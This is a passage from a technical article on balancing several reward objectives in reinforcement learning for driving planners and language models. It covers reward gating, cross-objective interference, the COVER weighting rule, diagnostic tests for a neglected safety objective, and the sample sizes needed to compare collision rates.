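In the driving experiment by Girgis and colleagues, the run that used NAVSIM's total score as its reward had four such gates. Its total score fell from 65.1 to 61.2 on real scenes and from 44.4 to 38.1 on synthetic ones. They attribute the drop to the lost signal, which may be part of the explanation. But progress also rose by 10.8 points while collision avoidance fell by 5.6, and a gate allows that kind of trade across scenes. The trade cannot be the whole explanation either, because the total score fell too.

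A designer can keep more of the signal by adding a graded safety score *s* outside the gate:

$$R = s + G \times R_{\text{other}}$$

Failed trajectories then still differ from one another, and the car can learn which failures were less serious. The length reward that Liu and colleagues gave only for correct answers has the same structure. Another option is to apply the gate only when the planner chooses among finished candidates, a step that doesn't need a gradient. The planner then has to predict which candidates will pass, and it still needs a fallback for scenes where none do.

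## Testing whether an objective is being neglected

Safety can decline while the combined reward rises, even with a floor, a cap or a gate. Anyone evaluating a training run therefore needs to record each reward dimension separately, and usually needs a few more runs to find the cause of a decline.

### What to record

The most basic record is the mean score on each dimension, measured regularly on scenes outside the training data. It helps to record the raw quantity behind each score too, because some scores are relative. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained language models with a conciseness reward for responses shorter than the running average. In one set of runs, this score fell from 1.00 to 0.97 even though the average response shrank from 989 tokens to 113.

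Training can learn about an objective only if its scores vary within a group of attempts, and the spread of the total matters too. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three attempts score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on another. Both rewards vary, but every total is 1, so GRPO gives all three attempts an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues expect normalising each reward separately to preserve the difference, but the two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites, so they cancel when added with equal weights.

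The weight to record is the one that multiplies the score in the update, after any softmax or rescaling. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) warns of a setup error that reduces training on several rewards to training on one. A quick way to check for this error is to set one weight to zero for one varied batch and confirm that the advantages change.

Each dimension's share of the gradient is the length of its weighted gradient divided by the sum of all the lengths:

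$$\text{share}_i = \frac{\|w_i \nabla J_i\|}{\sum_j \|w_j \nabla J_j\|}$$

This takes a separate gradient calculation for each dimension, so a designer might do it only every 50 or 100 updates. The record should also include the cosine of the angle between each pair of gradients, because lengths alone don't show whether an update improves safety. In the earlier example, a safety gradient of length 1 and a progress gradient of length 2 lie 120 degrees apart. Safety supplies a third of the total length, but a small step along their sum leaves safety unchanged.

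For pass-or-fail scores, it also helps to count each combination of passes and failures. If half of all trips are safe and half reach their destination, the averages are the same whether all the safe trips arrive or none do. In the mathematics runs by Yuan and colleagues, the combination that became more common was a wrong answer that met the format and length requirements.

### Why safety can fall as the combined reward rises

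Lu and Jiang use the name cross-objective interference for training that improves some objectives while others get worse. Their explanation starts from an idealised update that multiplies the probability of each attempt by exp(η*R*) and rescales the probabilities to sum to one, where *R* is the combined reward and η is a small step size. They prove that the average score on dimension *i* then changes by approximately

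$$\Delta \bar r_i \approx \eta\,\text{Cov}(r_i, R), \qquad \text{Cov}(r_i, R) = \sum_j w_j\,\text{Cov}(r_i, r_j)$$

with the covariance taken over attempts at the same prompt and then averaged over prompts. A dimension declines when this covariance is negative, as in the earlier example where training worked against safety because it conflicted with comfort. The combined reward itself rises, because its covariance with itself is its variance, which is never negative.

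Suppose a planner samples four trajectories with equal probability, and safety and progress each have a weight of 0.5. The scores are invented.

| Trajectory | Safety | Progress | Combined reward | Safety minus its mean | Combined reward minus its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.1 | −0.10 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.0 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | −0.3 | 0.00 |
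| Mean | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.70 | | |

Multiplying the last two columns and averaging gives a covariance of −0.005, or a correlation of −0.29. Safety has a variance of 0.035 and a covariance of −0.045 with progress, and half their sum is also −0.005. After one update with η = 1, the combined reward rises from 0.700 to 0.709 and safety falls from 0.800 to 0.795. Safety would improve only if its weight were above 0.5625.

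The covariance describes only the next step. If the updates continue, safety falls to about 0.78 after ten steps and then recovers towards 0.80, as trajectory C replaces the more dangerous D. A single measurement early in training would suggest a steady decline, so the covariance is worth recording throughout the run.

### Interference in language models

Lu and Jiang compared nine ways of combining rewards, including equal fixed weights, Lagrange multipliers, a smooth worst-dimension rule and the influence rule described earlier. On MATH-500, they rewarded accuracy, clarity and conciseness. They counted it as interference when one objective fell from its peak by more than both the usual step-to-step noise and 15% of its range while another improved.

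Including the paper's own method, 19 of 30 runs met this definition of interference, and accuracy was always the objective that declined. Eighteen of those runs used the two Qwen2.5 models, and the other used Qwen3-1.7B with equal fixed weights. In tests of two larger models, accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B but rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B. Finding no interference on one model is therefore weak evidence that another model will avoid it.

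To check whether accuracy fell because reinforcement learning was unstable, Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on each reward alone, with three seeds per reward.

| Rewards used | Final accuracy | Fall from peak accuracy | Final response length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.059 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.349 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.153 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.141 | 113 |

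Instability can account for a fall in accuracy of roughly 0.059, which is how much it fell when it was the only reward used in training. Accuracy fell further with all three rewards, which points to competition between them, and the short responses suggest that accuracy competed mainly with conciseness.

The covariance was a poor warning sign of neglect in these experiments. Accuracy fell well below its peak even though its covariance was negative on almost none of the training problems. In a summarisation task, coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054 even though its average covariance was slightly positive. Lu and Jiang attribute such misses to the law describing one step at a time. The law also describes an ideal update on the training prompts, whereas these falls were in test scores.

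The test also produced false alarms. In a safety task, harmlessness had a negative covariance on 44% of prompts, even though its score stayed at 0.999. When a score barely varies, the sign of its covariance is nearly random, so a designer should look at the size of the covariance as well as its sign.

### Raising a weight when the covariance is low

Lu and Jiang turn the signal into a weighting rule called COVER. For each objective, the program keeps a running average *c̄_i* of the covariance between the reward and the clipped advantage that training uses. The designer sets a target *c_i*\*, and the weight grows whenever the average falls short:

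$$u_i \leftarrow u_i + \eta_w \max(0,\; c_i^* - \bar c_i), \qquad w_i = e^{u_i}$$

Here η_w sets how fast the weights change. A weight never shrinks, though its share of the total can fall if others grow. When every objective meets its target, the weights don't change.

The table compares COVER with equal fixed weights. The MATH-500 results are averages over three seeds, using the best target for each model. The other results come from single runs.

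| Task and objective | Peak, equal weights | Final, equal weights | Final, COVER | Conciseness, equal weights and COVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 accuracy, 1.5B model | 0.507 | 0.358 | 0.435 | 0.959, 0.859 |
| MATH-500 accuracy, 7B model | 0.663 | 0.299 | 0.449 | Not reported |
| Programs that pass their tests | 0.565 | 0.424 | 0.475 | 0.864, 0.720 |
| Coverage in summaries | 0.241 | 0.054 | 0.053 | 0.944, 0.961 |
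| Easier mathematics (GSM8K) accuracy | 0.900 | 0.848 | 0.830 | 0.884, 0.932 |

COVER reduced gradual declines, but made outputs somewhat less concise where conciseness was measured. It didn't prevent the sudden collapse in summaries, where coverage fell by nearly half within ten steps, before the weight on coverage had grown much. Under GRPO, COVER did only as well as equal weights, even on the two models whose accuracy declined.

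The covariance may have contributed little to the best result on the 1.5B model. At that target, the average never reached the required level, so the program raised the accuracy weight at every step, up to 74% of the total. A fixed accuracy weight of 74% might have worked just as well. Lu and Jiang tested unequal fixed weights only on an instruction-following task, where they held the weights at COVER's averages. COVER scored higher than the fixed weights on following instructions (0.714 against 0.676) but lower on helpfulness (0.729 against 0.764). They conclude that the timing of the weight changes matters, but the two results look more like different trade-offs.

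A more serious risk is that raising an objective's weight when its covariance is low can put most of the weight on a measure that is saturated, faulty or both. In the safety task, the harmlessness score was already at its ceiling, so its covariance was near zero and COVER kept raising its weight, to about 71% of the total. The score came from a toxic-language classifier, which can miss a polite answer to a dangerous request.

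### From symptoms to causes

Similar declines can have different causes, so a designer should confirm the cause before changing the weights.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Run that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The safety weight is near zero, and the safety score has stalled or fallen | Weight collapse | Repeat the run with the weight fixed at its starting value. Safety should recover. |
| Safety has a normal weight and room to improve, but most groups have no spread in the score | No contrast between samples | Keep the weights and train on scenes where the policy fails about half the time. Safety should start to improve. |
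| The safety gradient often opposes another gradient, and one score falls as the other rises | Conflicting gradients | Continue from the same checkpoint without the other reward. Safety should improve. |
| The safety score is near its maximum and hardly varies | Saturated score | Test the same policy on harder scenes. New failures would mean the original scenes were too easy. |
| The safety score is steady or rising, but reviewers find more dangerous behaviour | Faulty safety measure | Train on the safety score alone and have people check the result. Dangerous behaviour with a high score would confirm the fault. |

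Gradient conflict is the easiest of these symptoms to over-interpret. *State-Dependent Objective Coordination for End-to-End Balance and Navigation* (2026) measured it at every update for a robot that has to balance and navigate. The gradients for the two objectives agreed weakly on average but conflicted in 28% to 32% of updates, depending on the robot's pitch. Frequent conflict can even be a sign that training has gone well, since Ambadkar and colleagues found that it became much more common once a policy reached the Pareto front, where improving one objective further makes another worse.

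Neglect can also occur without much conflict. In Lu and Jiang's runs, the cosines between gradients were mostly zero or positive. *ORPG* (2026), which trains language models to be useful and harmless, reports that its method gained most of its advantage while the gradients agreed. Removing conflicts would have changed little during that period.

Saturation and loss of contrast both reduce the spread in scores, but the mean score helps to distinguish them. In a tool-use task described in *SAW* (2026), the correctness reward levelled off quickly, and its spread relative to its mean fell almost to zero early in training. If a score levels off well below its maximum, the policy may be repeating the same mistake in every attempt.

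Limits elsewhere in the system can also distort a score. The length reward in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* peaks at 512 words, but the program cut responses off at 128 tokens, so the reward could only range from 0.61 to about 0.76 and always favoured longer responses. Logging the lowest and highest scores would reveal this kind of problem within a few batches.

A designer can also measure a reward's influence by deliberately corrupting it. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) trained models with corrupted length rewards and compared their correctness with that of models trained on clean length rewards. A designer could test a safety reward the same way, by swapping passes and failures in a known share of simulated scenes. If the policy's safety barely changes, the safety reward had little influence on training.

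### Separating weight collapse from other training failures

A run with jointly trained weights can fail because the safety objective lost its weight, or for ordinary reasons such as a learning rate that is too high. Comparing it with a run that differs in several ways cannot show which was the cause. *Two is better than one* is a good model for a controlled comparison. It compared two ways to add rewards, kept everything else fixed, and scaled the advantages to the same size so that larger steps could not explain the difference.

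Training a new policy from scratch with the final learned weights frozen tests whether those weights alone can cause the failure. If the new planner drives just as badly, the weights are enough to cause it. If it drives well, the cause is either how the weights changed during training or something unrelated. A further run can then replay the recorded weights step by step, without letting the loss change them. If the replay also fails, the sequence of weights was harmful. If it succeeds, the damage may have come from training the weights through features they share with the policy, as might have happened in the face-recognition networks described earlier.

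Gama and Grassi (2025) froze weights this way for supervised tasks in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*. They took the weights from methods that adapt them during training, smoothed them over time and retrained with the final values. The table gives the average percentage change in performance relative to training a separate network for each task, so higher is better.

| Dataset | Equal weights | Frozen learned weights | Best adaptive method |
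|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | −9.0 | −3.3 | −2.1 |
| Street scenes (Cityscapes) | −5.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Molecules (QM9) | −135.7 | −53.7 | −53.6 |

Freezing the weights preserved most of the benefit, so most of it came from their values. But on the molecules, weights frozen from the best-tuned adaptive run gave results from about −50% to −95%, so Gama and Grassi used weights from a run with a lower learning rate. One bad result with frozen weights is therefore weak evidence that the weights caused a failure.

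Adding a constant to one loss is a more specific test, because it changes jointly trained weights but has no effect under fixed ones. If a designer subtracts a constant from the safety loss and both the safety weight and the driving recover, the level of the losses probably caused the collapse. If the weight rises but the driving stays poor, something else is wrong. When the same test is run with fixed weights, any change beyond normal variation would suggest a coding error. The test won't work if the program subtracts each group's mean before applying the weights, because that removes the constant.

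Repeating each run with several seeds matters most when failures are erratic. With equal weights, the final accuracy of Lu and Jiang's 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.30 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.21. If a collapse occurs with 30% of seeds, there is a 34% chance that three runs will all miss it, and a 3% chance that ten will. Designers should keep the result for each seed. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* kept only summaries for its accuracy tests, so methods could not be compared seed by seed.

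Learned weights also need as much tuning as the hand-set weights they are compared with. If four settings are equally good and each is run once, the best run will on average beat the mean by about one standard deviation. With 36 settings, the advantage is about two standard deviations. Joint training has its own settings to tune, such as the starting weights and how fast they change. A fair comparison requires giving both approaches the same number of runs, picking the best setting of each on the same validation scenes, and then rerunning those two settings with new seeds on separate test scenes. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* recommends a shared evaluation framework to deal with under-tuned baselines. Jiao and colleagues did not publish EvaDrive's learned weights or any repeated runs, so others cannot make these comparisons from the paper.

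### Testing for rare failures

An ordinary test set may contain too few collisions to compare two planners. Suppose one planner collides in 1% of scenes and the other in 2%. If each is tested on 200 scenes, we would expect two collisions from the first and four from the second. The worse planner would still have a 27% chance of recording no more collisions than the better one.

For independent scenes, a standard approximation gives the number needed for each planner:

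$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.0295}{0.0001} \approx 2{,}300$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two collision rates. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the rates are equal, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With 1,000 scenes each, the chance of detecting it is about 45%. Distinguishing a collision rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% would take about 23,500 scenes for each planner.

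Checking one planner against a fixed limit takes fewer scenes. With 900 scenes and an alarm at 15 or more collisions, a planner with a 1% collision rate sets off the alarm about 4% of the time, and one with a 2% rate does so about 79% of the time. Running two planners on the same scenes can also reduce the number needed. About 800 shared scenes are enough in the best case, where the worse planner crashes in every scene where the better one does, plus some others.

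A separate test set of dangerous situations can reduce the number of scenes needed much further. Suppose all the collisions happen in the 5% of scenes where a pedestrian steps into the road, and the planners hit the pedestrian in 20% and 40% of those scenes. Their overall rates are still 1% and 2%, but about 80 of these scenes per planner are enough to tell them apart. The designer can then multiply each rate by 0.05 to estimate the overall rate, as long as collisions elsewhere are negligible. The designer has to check that assumption separately on ordinary scenes, because a planner could learn to stop for pedestrians and start hitting parked cars.

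These numbers are correct only if the scenes are independent. Scenes cut from the same drive share road, weather and traffic, so their outcomes may be correlated. With ten scenes per drive and a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes within a drive, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, from 2,300 scenes to about 4,400.
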